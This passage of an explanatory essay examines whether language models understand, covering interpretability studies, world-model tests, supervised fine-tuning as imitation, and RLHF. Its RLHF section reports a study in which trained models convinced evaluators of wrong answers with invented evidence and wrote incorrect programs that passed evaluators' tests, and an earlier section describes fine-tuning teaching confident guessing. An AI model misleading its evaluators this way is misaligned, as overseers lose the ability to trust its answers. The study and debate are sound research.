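1. It turns each number into an angle. For a frequency *k*, the number *a* becomes the angle *wa*, where *w* = 2π*k*/113. The network stores the angle as cos(*wa*) and sin(*wa*).
2. It adds the two angles using the standard identities cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*)cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*)sin(*wb*) and sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = sin(*wa*)cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*)sin(*wb*).
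3. It scores every possible answer *c* by computing cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)). The score is 1 for the right answer and lower for every other.
4. It adds up the scores for five frequencies (*k* = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and gives the answer with the highest total.

Angles suit this task because a full turn doesn't change where an angle ends, so 150/113 of a turn ends in the same place as 37/113. The network needs several frequencies because a single one barely separates the right answer from the runner-up, which scores 0.998. An answer that scores close to the right one at one frequency usually scores much lower at the others.

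Nanda and colleagues tested this account by altering the network. Removing any of the five frequencies from its output made its performance much worse, while removing everything except those five cut its loss by 70%. They also replaced 433 of the network's 512 neurons with the formulas their account predicted, and accuracy did not change.

They could then follow the method as it formed. For the first 1,400 passes, the network only memorized. Between passes 1,400 and 9,400, it built the circular method, but its accuracy on new pairs stayed low because the memorized answers still interfered. It then discarded the memorized answers, and its accuracy on new pairs rose sharply. Anyone who tested the network on new pairs at pass 9,000 would have concluded that it had only memorized, although most of the general method was already in place.

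The network came to use the circular method because of weight decay, a common training setting that constantly shrinks a network's weights. Memorizing fitted the training pairs equally well but needed larger weights. Without weight decay or some similar pressure, the networks did not learn to generalize. With enough training data, the delay disappeared and the network improved on training pairs and new pairs at the same time.

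For some time, networks seemed to have no comparably neat solution for multiplication on such a clock, because researchers who looked for frequencies found a dense jumble of them. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes the jumble to the researchers' mathematical tool, which suited addition rather than multiplication. On a clock with 7 hours, every number except 0 is a power of 3, once full turns are dropped. For example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³. Multiplying 2 by 6 then only requires adding the exponents, which gives 3⁵, or 5, the correct answer. Networks that learn multiplication use this trick to turn it into addition. As with Othello's black and white discs, researchers had been looking for the structure in the wrong terms.

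### Inside a commercial model

These networks are small and each does one task. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. Their method, described in a companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*, approximates parts of the original model with a more readable "replacement model", which here had 30 million features. For a given prompt, the researchers traced which features influenced which others, then tested the resulting hypothesis by intervening in the original model.

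Researchers asked a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". The model had therefore used Texas as an intermediate step, although it also had a more direct route from Dallas to Austin.

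In another experiment, Lindsey and colleagues asked a model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. The model did much of the computation with features that the three languages shared. When the researchers replaced the features for "opposite" with features for "synonym" taken from an English prompt, the model gave a synonym of "small" in the language of the original prompt.

The model also prepared rhymes in advance. Given a first line ending in "grab it", it wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model began the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, both the rhyme and the words leading up to it changed. In 25 other poems, they inserted features for an unrelated word at the line break, and the model ended the line with that word 70% of the time. The model was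 trained to predict one token at a time, but it could still prepare for a word several tokens ahead. The researchers found such features in only about half of the poems they studied.

To add 36 and 59, the model used two routes at once. One used the numbers' approximate sizes to estimate that the sum was near 92. The other used only the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the sum ends in 5. The only number that fits both results is 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model generated an explanation in which it added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens.

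Lindsey and colleagues explain the mismatch by how the model learned the two skills. It learned to explain sums from people's explanations in its training text, and learned to do them through whatever adjustments improved its answers. So in this case the model's explanation was imitation, but its method for getting the sum was not copied from the text, since people do not usually write sums out that way.

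The last-digit route relies on a memorized addition table, the same one people memorize, and the model also used it outside explicit sums. The feature for adding 6 and 9 was active in a column of astronomical measurements, where an observation that began at minute 6 and lasted about 39 minutes should end at minute 45. It was also active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, just before the year. The journal's volume numbers start from 1960, so volume 36 appeared in 1995 (36 + 1959). When the researchers swapped the feature for one that adds 9 and 9, the model's prediction changed to 1998. A model that only matched phrases would be unlikely to use the same feature for a citation and a sum.

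We don't know how typical these examples are. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even for those, they captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing. Tools designed to find recognizable concepts are also more likely to detect tidy mechanisms than messy ones. The examples show that a commercial model contains such mechanisms, but not that most of its answers depend on them.

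### Incoherent maps

The best-known evidence on the other side comes from *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), in which Vafa, Chen and colleagues trained language models on taxi routes through Manhattan. Each route was written as a starting point, a destination and a list of turns such as "N" or "SW". One model was trained on shortest routes, another on shortest routes calculated with some random variation in street lengths, and a third on random routes. All three almost always proposed legal turns, and 97% of the first model's routes were the shortest possible.

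Legal turns are weak evidence that a model has a map. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000. A program that picks columns at random, without tracking the board, makes a legal move more than 99% of the time because columns are so rarely full. A better test compares two routes that reach the same intersection and are headed for the same destination. A model with a coherent map should allow the same continuations after both. A perfect map scores 1 on this test. The models trained on shortest routes scored 0.10 and 0.05, and the one trained on wandering routes scored 0.50.

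The researchers also tried to draw the map implied by the wandering model's routes. It had streets that ran in impossible directions and streets that passed over others. A map drawn from correct routes, with random errors added at the same rate as the model's, looked much more like Manhattan.

The problem appeared in practice when the researchers forced detours. Without detours, 99% of the shortest-route model's routes were valid. When they replaced 1% of its turns with the legal turn it ranked lowest, the share of valid routes fell to 66%, and when they replaced 10%, it fell to 6%. The wandering model did far better, and still completed about half its routes when they replaced three-quarters of its turns.

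Large language models showed similar incoherence. GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle about how three people were seated. But when two sets of clues left the same arrangements open, it often gave different answers about what could be added, and it scored 0.21 on the consistency test. The other models scored between 0.08 and 0.53. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores are weak evidence about current ones.

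All these tests infer the map from the model's output. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, looked inside the wandering model and reached a different conclusion. Probing identified 99.6% of the intersections with at least 90% accuracy. The model also represented which streets connected them and the direction of the destination. In the main intervention, they changed the model's represented position to a different intersection, one move from the destination. The model then chose the turn that would have been right from there in 93% of 200 test cases, and in none of them without the change.

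So the model had a good map but sometimes lost track of its position. It represented about 4,500 intersections in a space with only 1,600 dimensions, so their directions overlapped, and activating one partly activated others. Researchers call this overlap *superposition*. When the model was still far from the destination on a long journey, which was very rare in training, the signal for its current position grew weak. Another intersection's signal could then determine the next turn, and the model chose one that was legal there but not at its actual position. Artificially strengthening the correct signal raised the share of routes with no illegal turn from 91.5% to 97.3%. The score on the consistency test rose from 0.52 to 0.69, so this fixed only part of the problem.

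Beckmann and colleagues' results for the other two models, which were trained on shortest routes, support Vafa's original conclusion. These models were better at finding short routes than the wandering model, but their maps were much worse. Changing the represented position worked more than half the time at 94% of intersections in the wandering model, but at only about 15% and 17% in the other two.

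### Orbits and pictures

A model can also predict the world accurately without the principle a scientist would use. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a language model on simulated planetary orbits, and it learned to predict the planets' positions very accurately. They then trained it a little further to predict the forces on the planets, and searched for the equation that best described its predictions. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them. The equation they found did not resemble this law at all, and it changed from one set of solar systems to another.

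A physicist who understood the orbits through gravity would have needed few examples to give the forces, and would have used the same law everywhere. By that standard, the model did not have Newton's principle. It is less clear what the model did have. Predicting an orbit does not require a force law. Kepler, for example, described planetary orbits accurately decades before Newton explained them. Further training also changes the model, so a poor result might mean that the training failed to make use of something the model already represented.

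*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) shows that a network can produce a perfect output even when its internal structure is disorderly. The researchers took networks from Picbreeder, a website where visitors repeatedly chose images they liked and software produced variations on them. Each network draws one picture, such as a skull. They then used conventional training to make other networks draw almost identical pictures. Changing a single weight in the Picbreeder skull network could open the mouth or close an eye, whereas similar changes in the conventionally trained network distorted the picture in ways that matched no part of a skull.

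They call the second kind of representation fractured, because the network handles what should be one thing, such as the skull's symmetry, in separate pieces, and entangled, because things that should be independent affect one another. They suggest that large language models may have the same defect, which would make it harder for them to generalize and to build on what they know. The experiment only weakly supports this. Nothing in a single picture of a skull shows a network that jaws move, whereas a language model trains on many descriptions of the same things in different situations, which favors representing those things separately.

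### Real structure alongside shortcuts

Beckmann and Queloz conclude that language models contain the kind of structure that understanding requires, but that this structure operates alongside memorized fragments and shallow rules of thumb. A person who has found a principle tends to drop the tricks it replaces, whereas a model often keeps them and runs several methods in parallel. Beckmann and Queloz therefore think it is more useful to ask which mechanisms produce a given answer than whether the model as a whole understands.

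Claude 3.5 Haiku's two routes from Dallas to Austin fit this view well, as do the late stages of Othello. The network that learned clock addition fits it less well, because it ended up with one general method and little else, so neural networks do not always keep many methods. But that network had a single task, thousands of passes through the same data, and constant pressure toward smaller weights. A language model has to learn a vast number of skills at once, and there may be much less pressure on it to simplify how it performs any one of them.

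The wandering taxi model's illegal turns came mostly from interference between correct representations, rather than from shortcuts. Something similar may happen in larger models. Beckmann and colleagues cite work by Lepori and colleagues (2026), who found that language models can form a representation from information in the prompt and then fail to use it when the task requires it. So a wrong answer may mean that a model lacks the relevant structure, or that it has the structure but did not apply it.

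Shallow grouping can also be a step toward real structure. Early in training, a wandering model represented intersections with the same legal turns similarly, and it learned to reliably tell individual intersections apart only later. Much of the grouping remained and was useful. When the model mistook one intersection for another, the two often allowed the same turns, so the mistake did no immediate harm.

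The training data seems to have a large effect on how much real structure a model learns. Vafa and colleagues also tested two Othello networks that Li and colleagues had trained, one on random games and one on championship games. The network trained on random games passed their consistency tests and handled forced moves, while the one trained on championship games did badly on both. Shortest routes and championship games contain only the choices that an expert navigator or player would make. Random games also include bad moves and show which moves are possible after them.

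The comparison is not entirely fair, because the random datasets were much larger, with 20 million games against about 140,000 and 91 million routes against 2.9 million. But the taxi model trained on varied shortest routes had 31 million examples and the same number of weights as the model trained on random routes, and its map was still poor. If the same holds for language, a model trained only on experts' finished answers would probably miss much of what the experts know. Pre-training text is more varied, since it also includes mistakes, corrections and arguments about why something failed.

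## Supervised fine-tuning: copying expert answers

In a typical SFT example, the request might be "Explain to a ten-year-old why the sky is blue" and the answer three sentences by a physics teacher. Developers join the two into one text, with special tokens to mark where the answer begins and ends, and train the model to predict it. The loss is the same as in pre-training, except that usually only the answer's tokens count. For a request *x* and an answer with *n* tokens, *y*₁ to *y*ₙ, it is

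*L* = −(1/*n*) Σ ln *q*(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₜ₋₁),

where *q* is the probability that the model gives each token of the teacher's answer, given the request and the teacher's earlier tokens. The result is a network of the same size, with somewhat different weights, that usually responds to a request with an answer like those in the examples.

This loss gives every token of an answer equal weight, so "scatters", the word that gives the physical explanation, counts no more than a word in a friendly opening phrase. Tone, layout and stock phrases recur in thousands of answers, while a particular fact may appear in only one. A model can therefore lower its loss on new examples much faster by learning how experts write than by learning what they know.

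During supervised fine-tuning, the model predicts each token from the expert's earlier tokens, but when it answers a user, it has to continue from its own earlier tokens, including any mistakes.

### When small errors grow

Robotics researchers studied this problem before large language models existed. They call learning from demonstrations imitation learning. Its simplest form is behavior cloning, which trains a system to predict the expert's next action. SFT is behavior cloning in which the actions are tokens.

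Suppose a cloned driver chooses the wrong action with probability ε in the situations an expert gets into. Expert drivers stay in their lane, so their demonstrations contain few examples of steering back from the shoulder. One small error can take the clone to the shoulder, where it has little to copy and makes further errors. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) show in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that if a task has *T* steps and the loss at each step is at most 1, the clone's total loss can exceed the expert's by as much as ε*T*².

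They proposed a remedy called DAgger. The clone drives, the expert says what they would have done in each situation the clone reached, and these corrections are added to the training data. The extra loss is then at most about *u*ε*T*, where *u* is the most loss a single wrong action can add if the expert takes over afterward, and ε is the error rate in situations the clone itself gets into. If the loss is the number of disagreements with the expert, *u* is at most 1 and the bound is ε*T*.

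With ε = 0.01 and *T* = 100, the bound is 0.01 × 100² = 100 without correction and 0.01 × 100 = 1 with it. The cost of a 100-step task can't exceed 100, so the first bound rules nothing out. A simple case from *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives a more informative number. The clone in this case never recovers from its first mistake, and every step from then on has a cost of 1. The chance that the first mistake comes at step *t* is ε(1 − ε)<sup>*t*−1</sup>, so the expected cost over 100 steps is about 37. A clone that recovered from each mistake immediately would have an expected cost of 1.

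A language model that makes a mistake in the second line of a proof is in a similar position, because experts' finished proofs rarely contain mistakes followed by corrections. Some researchers, including Yann LeCun, have suggested that this is a fundamental limit on models that write one token at a time.

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that the growth is often avoidable. The older argument takes ε as given, but they asked how small the errors become if the clone trains with the logarithmic loss that language models use, instead of a loss that only counts wrong choices. Longer demonstrations contain more evidence about the expert, and under the right conditions the error per step shrinks with their length, which cancels the extra growth. Their proof considers whole demonstrations rather than single steps. Until the clone first departs from the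 expert, both follow the same path, so the chance of a departure is the same whichever of them chooses the actions.

For an expert who always does the same thing in the same situation, the clone's expected total reward falls short of the expert's by at most

8*R* ln(2*N*/δ)/*n*,

with probability at least 1 − δ. Here *R* is the largest possible total reward, *N* is the number of candidate policies (rules for choosing actions) and *n* is the number of demonstrations. The number of steps does not appear. If an answer earns 1 for being right and 0 otherwise, a million candidates and 14,000 demonstrations limit the shortfall to about 0.01 with 95% confidence, whether an answer has ten steps or ten thousand.

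The result requires the candidates to include the expert's own policy and to share what they learn across steps, as language models do by using the same weights for every token. If each step earns its own reward, *R* and therefore the bound grow only linearly with *T*. Quadratic growth can remain if each step has a separate policy, or if the expert's choices are partly random and every step earns a reward. When Foster and colleagues cloned experts at a simulated walking task and an Atari game, the shortfall did not grow with the length of the task. Length also made little difference in simplified tests with language models, although those results were less clear-cut.

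Language models may not meet the condition that the candidates include the expert. In *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) showed that when this condition fails, as when a small model copies a much larger one, the clone's error can exceed the best candidate's by a factor that grows with the length of the answer. They proved that no method that trains by adding up a loss over individual tokens can avoid this. Human experts may also rely on information they don't write down, such as what a physician noticed while examining a patient.

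These results are about how closely a copy matches the expert, so they don't show whether the copy understands anything. They suggest that imperfect copying should be most visible in long tasks where a model has to recover from its own mistakes.

### ChatGPT's style without its abilities

In early 2023, several groups fine-tuned small open models on ChatGPT's answers, and some reported that the resulting models were nearly as good as ChatGPT. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues tested such claims in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023). They gathered ChatGPT conversations that people had posted online, including about 50,000 from a sharing website, and fine-tuned base models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens. About 70 crowd workers then compared the fine-tuned models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 new requests, without knowing which was which.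 The workers rated about 70% of the fine-tuned models' answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better.

The imitators did much worse on tests with definite answers. Gudibande and colleagues used exam questions from many subjects, short programming problems, and Natural Questions, a test of facts found in Wikipedia. Fine-tuning on the conversations did not improve the base models on any of the three, even with more conversations. ChatGPT answered 31 percent of Natural Questions correctly.

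| Base model | No fine-tuning | Fine-tuned on varied conversations | Fine-tuned on similar factual questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 17 | 10 | 22 |
| LLaMA 13B | 20 | 15 | 27 |

But the imitators did copy ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT's answer to a request contained a list, the base model's answer also had one 13% of the time, the imitator's 81%, and a second answer from ChatGPT 83%. GPT-4 judged that 57% of the base model's answers had an authoritative tone, compared with 98% of both the imitator's and ChatGPT's. One request was to explain how a certain reinforcement learning method improves on an older one. The imitator's answer had an overview, a list of differences and a closing summary, like ChatGPT's, but it was completely wrong.

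This is the clearest case of what the imitation argument describes. The crowd workers, most of whom were probably not experts in what they were judging, gave high ratings to answers that only sounded expert. Gudibande and colleagues had removed programming requests, which they considered too hard for crowd workers to judge.

Gudibande and colleagues trace the failure to the base models. ChatGPT had acquired far more knowledge and skill in pre-training than LLaMA had, and they argue that it is unreasonable to expect a dataset perhaps a thousandth the size of the pre-training data to make up the difference. Larger base models did steadily better on the tests. So the experiment shows that a weak model does not gain a strong model's abilities by copying a comparatively small set of its answers. ChatGPT had also gone through SFT, but it started from a stronger base model, so the experiment doesn't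 show that ChatGPT had only style.

The models in the last column of the table also learned by copying ChatGPT, yet the larger one closed 7 of the 11 points between its base model and ChatGPT. They trained on about 6,000 short questions and answers that ChatGPT had written in the style of the test. So few questions could hardly have contained many of the test's answers. Most of the gain probably came from learning to produce, in the expected form, facts that the base model had already picked up. Similarly, the drop from 20 to 15 after training on conversations need not mean that the model lost a quarter of its facts. Gudibande and colleagues attribute such drops to a mismatch between the conversational training data and the tests.

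### Learning to guess

Copying an expert who knows more than the model can also make the model less truthful. Suppose an example answer names the singer of an obscure song, and the model did not learn the name in pre-training. The model can still lower its loss by confidently naming some singer, as the example does. Putting half its probability on "I don't know" would add ln 2, or about 0.69, to the total loss for that answer. After many such examples, the model learns to guess. Gudibande and colleagues give this as a reason to avoid teaching new facts in fine-tuning, and credit the idea to several others, including John Schulman, a cofounder of OpenAI.

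Training can also teach the model to withhold what it knows. This happens if the person writing the example doesn't know the singer and says so, but the model does. The best answer to copy depends on what the model knows, and the person writing it usually can't tell.

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested the first problem in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* by fine-tuning a model on factual questions and varying the share whose answers it did not already know. The model learned the unfamiliar facts more slowly than the familiar ones. As it learned the unfamiliar facts, it became more likely to give wrong answers about things it had known before. Stopping training early avoided much of the harm, because by then the model had learned few of the unfamiliar facts.

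A confident false answer therefore doesn't show whether a model understands the subject. The model may not understand it at all, or it may understand it reasonably well but answer every question confidently, even when it lacks the answer.

### Does fine-tuning add abilities or select them?

In *LIMA*, Zhou and colleagues (2023) proposed the *superficial alignment hypothesis*, that "a model's knowledge and capabilities are learnt almost entirely during pretraining". Later training would then mostly teach the model which of its many learned formats to use with people, and a small number of examples should be enough. They fine-tuned a LLaMA model with 65 billion parameters on 1,000 carefully chosen requests and answers, with no RLHF, and it became good at following instructions. Much of the evidence for this came from asking which of two models' answers was better. The experiment with ChatGPT's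 imitators, published the same month, showed how easily style can sway such comparisons.

Raghavendra and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, objected that style and reasoning improve at different rates. About 100 examples were enough to teach a model the style of an answer, but its reasoning kept improving with more examples, roughly following a power law. The researchers also fine-tuned one copy of Llama 3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 general examples and another on 1,000 examples of a particular task, such as grade-school mathematics. The second did far better on that task. If fine-tuning taught only how to talk to users, the general examples should have worked nearly as well.

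The two sides were partly using different standards, since nobody had said how much a model may improve in fine-tuning before the change stops being superficial. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, proposed measuring the information that has to be added to a model. Let θ be the model's weights and δ a target score on a task *T*. The complexity of the task, given the model, is the length of the shortest program that can use the weights to reach that score:

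*C*(*T*<sub>δ</sub> | θ) = min {length(*P*) : score(*P*<sub>θ</sub>) ≥ δ}.

The program might contain a prompt, fine-tuning examples, or a small set of additional weights, all of which count towards its length in compressed form. The hypothesis is then that many tasks that would otherwise need a long program need only a short one when a pre-trained model is available. No procedure can find the shortest program in general, so any program that reaches the target score gives only an upper limit on the minimum length.

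Some of these limits are very low. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, the three pre-trained models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% without adaptation. A program of 4,358 bits (545 bytes, or about 90 words of English text) raised the score of the largest, Olmo 3 32B, to 72.2%. With 151 kilobytes, about the size of a small photograph, the model reached 78.4%. On English-to-French translation, a program of 3,992 bits raised a smaller model's BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations, from 22.6 to 34.4.

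It is hard to see how 545 bytes could contain a method for reading and solving word problems, so most of the ability must have been in the weights already. A short program can produce a new ability if it uses enough computation, which program length does not measure. For example, the rules of Go and a learning procedure fit in a short program, and AlphaZero showed that such a program can train a superhuman player from a network that initially had no skill at Go. But the programs in these experiments used far less computation. The shortest were mostly prompts, which involve no training, and many of the others fine-tuned the model briefly on a small set of examples.

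Including a target score in the definition also answers much of Raghavendra and colleagues' objection, because a task can need little added information to reach 72% but a great deal to reach 95%. Vergara-Browne and colleagues could not improve much on 78.4% even with their largest programs, and they suggest that higher scores may take considerably more information.

Their results support the hypothesis less for smaller models. SmolLM3, with 3 billion parameters, needed a program of about 6.2 gigabytes, roughly the size of the model itself, to reach its best GSM8K score. Post-training also raised SmolLM3's best score from 58.4% to 82.8%, so it did more than make existing abilities easier to reach, although its data included GSM8K's training problems. After pre-training, Olmo 3 7B needed a program of about 5 million bits to reach its best score. After post-training, programs longer than 10,000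 bits improved its score little.

### From what a model represents to what it answers

To select an ability, training has to connect it to the model's answers. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) studied this connection in six open base models and their post-trained versions. Laubrock trained linear probes to test whether a model's activations contained the correct judgment, then compared the probes with the model's own answers. The measure, *d*′, is 0 for a judge that performs at chance. At *d*′ = 1, the judge puts two items in the right order 76% of the time, and a negative value means the judge tends to get the order wrong.

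One task was to say whether statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China" were true. In every base model, probes of the activations separated the true statements from the false ones perfectly. But the OLMo 2 and Apertus base models nearly always answered "False", and their answers scored only 0.80 and −0.88. After SFT, the scores rose to 3.36 for OLMo 2 and 4.54, the highest the test could register, for Apertus. The base models' activations already combined the city's location with the "not", and SFT made the answers depend on the result.

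A probe can find information that a model doesn't use, so Laubrock also swapped activations between the base and fine-tuned versions. From about the middle of the network onward, the improvement transferred with the activations at the positions after the statement, where the model forms its answer. The pattern was less clear in earlier layers. At layer 12 of OLMo 2, copying the fine-tuned model's activations for the statement itself into the base model transferred 82% of the improvement. SFT also changed how OLMo 2 represented a negated sentence, so the results only partly support the superficial alignment hypothesis.

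Post-training had the opposite effect on a second task, judging whether a person or an AI had written a German text. Probes and simple classifiers based on word counts were usually right, but the models' own answers were often no better than chance and sometimes worse. Post-training lowered *d*′ by a further 0.34 on average. In the models with a saved version from each stage, most of the drop came during SFT. Laubrock searched the SFT data of two models and found that both had over two thousand requests to judge whether a statement was true, but none to judge who had written a text.

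To test whether such examples make the difference, Laubrock fine-tuned the OLMo 2 base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations plus 1,994 judgments about whether a human or an AI had written German news texts. On a separate set of newspaper articles, the model scored 2.18 when trained with correct labels and −0.06 with random ones. On short chat messages, however, it did worse with correct labels (−0.58) than with random ones (−0.21). Features that suggest AI authorship in news often suggest human authorship in chat messages. The model's answers about the chats closely followed the output of a probe that Laubrock had fitted to news texts in the base model. A small amount of SFT had connected the answers to a cue the base model already represented, and the model kept using that cue where it was misleading.

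That is a failure of understanding by most standards, since someone who grasped why the cue worked for news would have had reason to distrust it in chats. But the negated statements show that the same kind of training can also connect answers to a correct judgment. SFT rewards any internal method that reproduces the example answers, and the available methods depend mostly on pre-training. If the model learned a general way to add numbers in pre-training, a few examples may be enough to make it use that. If it learned only a collection of tricks, the same examples will make it use those, and its answers may look just as expert. Whether the finished model understands a subject therefore depends much more on what the base model had already learned than on the fact that SFT is imitation.

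## Reinforcement learning from human feedback: learning what people approve

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) requires people to write good answers, whereas RLHF only requires them to recognize them. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. In RLHF, the model also writes its own answers instead of learning to match existing ones, and an answer that no person has written can earn the highest reward. "Imitation" therefore describes RLHF less literally than it describes SFT. The worry is instead that the model learns to write whatever people approve of, including answers that only sound right.

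### From comparisons to scores

Liu and colleagues take an example from PRISM, a collection of people's choices between models' answers. Someone asked who the president of South Africa was. Flan-T5-XXL answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 answered that it was Cyril Ramaphosa as of its last update, and suggested checking a recent source. The person chose GPT-4's answer, which was correct but also longer and more careful. The recorded choice does not show which of these qualities led the person to choose it.

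Developers use many such choices to train the reward model. They usually start from a language model and replace the layer that outputs next-token probabilities with one that outputs a single number, the score. They then fit the scores to people's choices with the *Bradley–Terry formula*, which dates from 1952. If *r*(A) and *r*(B) are the scores of two answers to the same request, the probability that a person prefers A is

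P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(*r*(A) − *r*(B))</sup>).

Equal scores mean a 50% preference, a gap of 1 means 73%, and a gap of 3 means 95%. Training adjusts the reward model's weights to make people's actual choices as probable as possible.

Only the differences between scores matter in this formula. Adding 5 to every score changes nothing, so no particular score means "true" or "good enough". When raters compare two false answers, the more appealing one still gets the higher score. The formula also assumes that all raters share the same preferences and differ only by chance. In practice they often disagree. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) cites two early projects in which pairs of raters agreed 68% and 72% of the time. The formula gives equal weight to the choices of a rater who knows the subject and one who does not.

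### The best policy for a given reward

Developers then train the language model to raise its score while staying close to its starting point, which is usually the SFT model. Let π be the model's policy, meaning the probability it gives to each possible answer *y* to a request *x*, and let π₀ be the policy it started with. Training aims to maximize

E[*r*(*x*, *y*)] − β KL(π ‖ π₀),

where E is the average over answers drawn from π, KL is the measure of mismatch introduced with pre-training, and β sets the cost of moving away from π₀. Without the penalty, as Korbak and colleagues explain, the best policy would be to give the highest-scoring answer every time. Training would also push the model toward any answer that the reward model had overrated by mistake.

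With the penalty, the best policy is

π*(*y* | *x*) = π₀(*y* | *x*) e<sup>*r*(*x*, *y*)/β</sup> / *Z*(*x*),

where *Z*(*x*) makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, substitute π* into the objective, which becomes β ln *Z*(*x*) − β KL(π ‖ π*). The first term does not depend on π, and the second is smallest when π equals π*. Korbak and colleagues note that the result has the form of Bayes' rule, with the starting probability as the prior and e<sup>*r*/β</sup> in the place of the evidence. But the reward is evidence of what people like, and it is evidence of what is true only to the extent that people like true answers.

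Suppose a model has two possible answers to a question. A plain, correct answer has a starting probability of 0.6 and a reward of 1. A polished but wrong answer has a starting probability of 0.4 and a reward of 2, because 73% of raters prefer it. With β = 0.5, the weights are 0.6 × e² ≈ 4.4 for the correct answer and 0.4 × e⁴ ≈ 21.8 for the wrong one. Training on this fairly mild preference therefore raises the wrong answer's probability from 0.4 to 21.8/26.3, or about 0.83.

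The result depends on the starting probabilities as well as the rewards. If the correct answer had started at 99%, the same rewards would have raised the wrong answer only from 1% to about 7%. An answer with a starting probability of zero stays at zero, whatever its reward. Real models rarely give an answer a probability of exactly zero, but training can reward only the answers the model writes, and an answer it would write once in a billion attempts will almost certainly never appear.

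RLHF therefore mostly shifts probability among answers that earlier training already made possible, though the shift can be very large. At β = 0.5, an answer with an initial probability of one in a million would end up above 99% if its reward were 10 points higher than that of every alternative. The formula treats each request separately, but in a real network all requests share the same weights, so a change that raises the reward on one can alter the answers to others.

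Many developers skip the reward model and use *direct preference optimization*, which trains the language model directly on people's choices. Liu and colleagues derive it from the same formula for the best policy, so a mild preference for polished wrong answers would have the same effect with this method.

### Convincing wrong answers

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) tested whether this happens with real people. In one task, a model answered a two-option question about a passage of around 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. Evaluators had three minutes to decide which option was right, and they could consult the passage. In the other task, a model wrote a program, and evaluators had ten minutes to decide whether it was correct. They could run it on their own test cases. The evaluators were 35 experienced readers and 10 students who knew the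 programming language, and they earned more for correct judgments.

The researchers trained the question-answering model separately with two reward models. One was fitted to votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers, and the other to people's judgments of arguments in this task. For programming they had too few human judgments to fit a reward model, so they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests for each problem, since evaluators in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests. In all three cases, training hardly increased how often the model's answers were correct, but the evaluators approved more of them.

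| Task and reward | Change in approval (points) | Wrong judgments by evaluators | Wrong answers that evaluators accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific judgments | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last column covers only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, so harder questions cannot explain the increase. Before training, the model's arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves or cited irrelevant evidence. After training, they were more consistent and their invented evidence was more convincing. Its incorrect programs became harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote. When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded the model for being correct, its answers improved,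 and its wrong answers misled people far less often.

Part of this apparently strong support for the imitation argument depends on a peculiarity of the experiment. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the reward models for the reading task received the question, the two options and the argument, but not the passage. They could therefore reward an argument for sounding plausible but could not check it. The model in training received only the beginning of each passage. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o check these shortened passages, and it judged that 86–88% of the questions could no longer be answered from them.

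They then repeated the training with Chatbot Arena votes, using a newer language model that reasoned before answering and giving the whole passage to both it and the reward model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept the newer model but went back to shortened and missing passages, accuracy stayed close to chance. They did not repeat the human evaluation or retrain with the task-specific reward. Their criticism also applies less to the programming result. The code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, but they would be somewhat surprised if that explained most of the effect.

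Wen and colleagues replied in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong, that they had deliberately withheld the passage from the reward model to simulate raters who have no time to check a long text. That situation is realistic, but withholding the passage is an extreme version of it, since even a hurried rater can look something up. Across the two experiments, the same kind of training taught a model to answer correctly when the reward model could check its answers, and to argue persuasively when it could not.

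### Agreeing with the user

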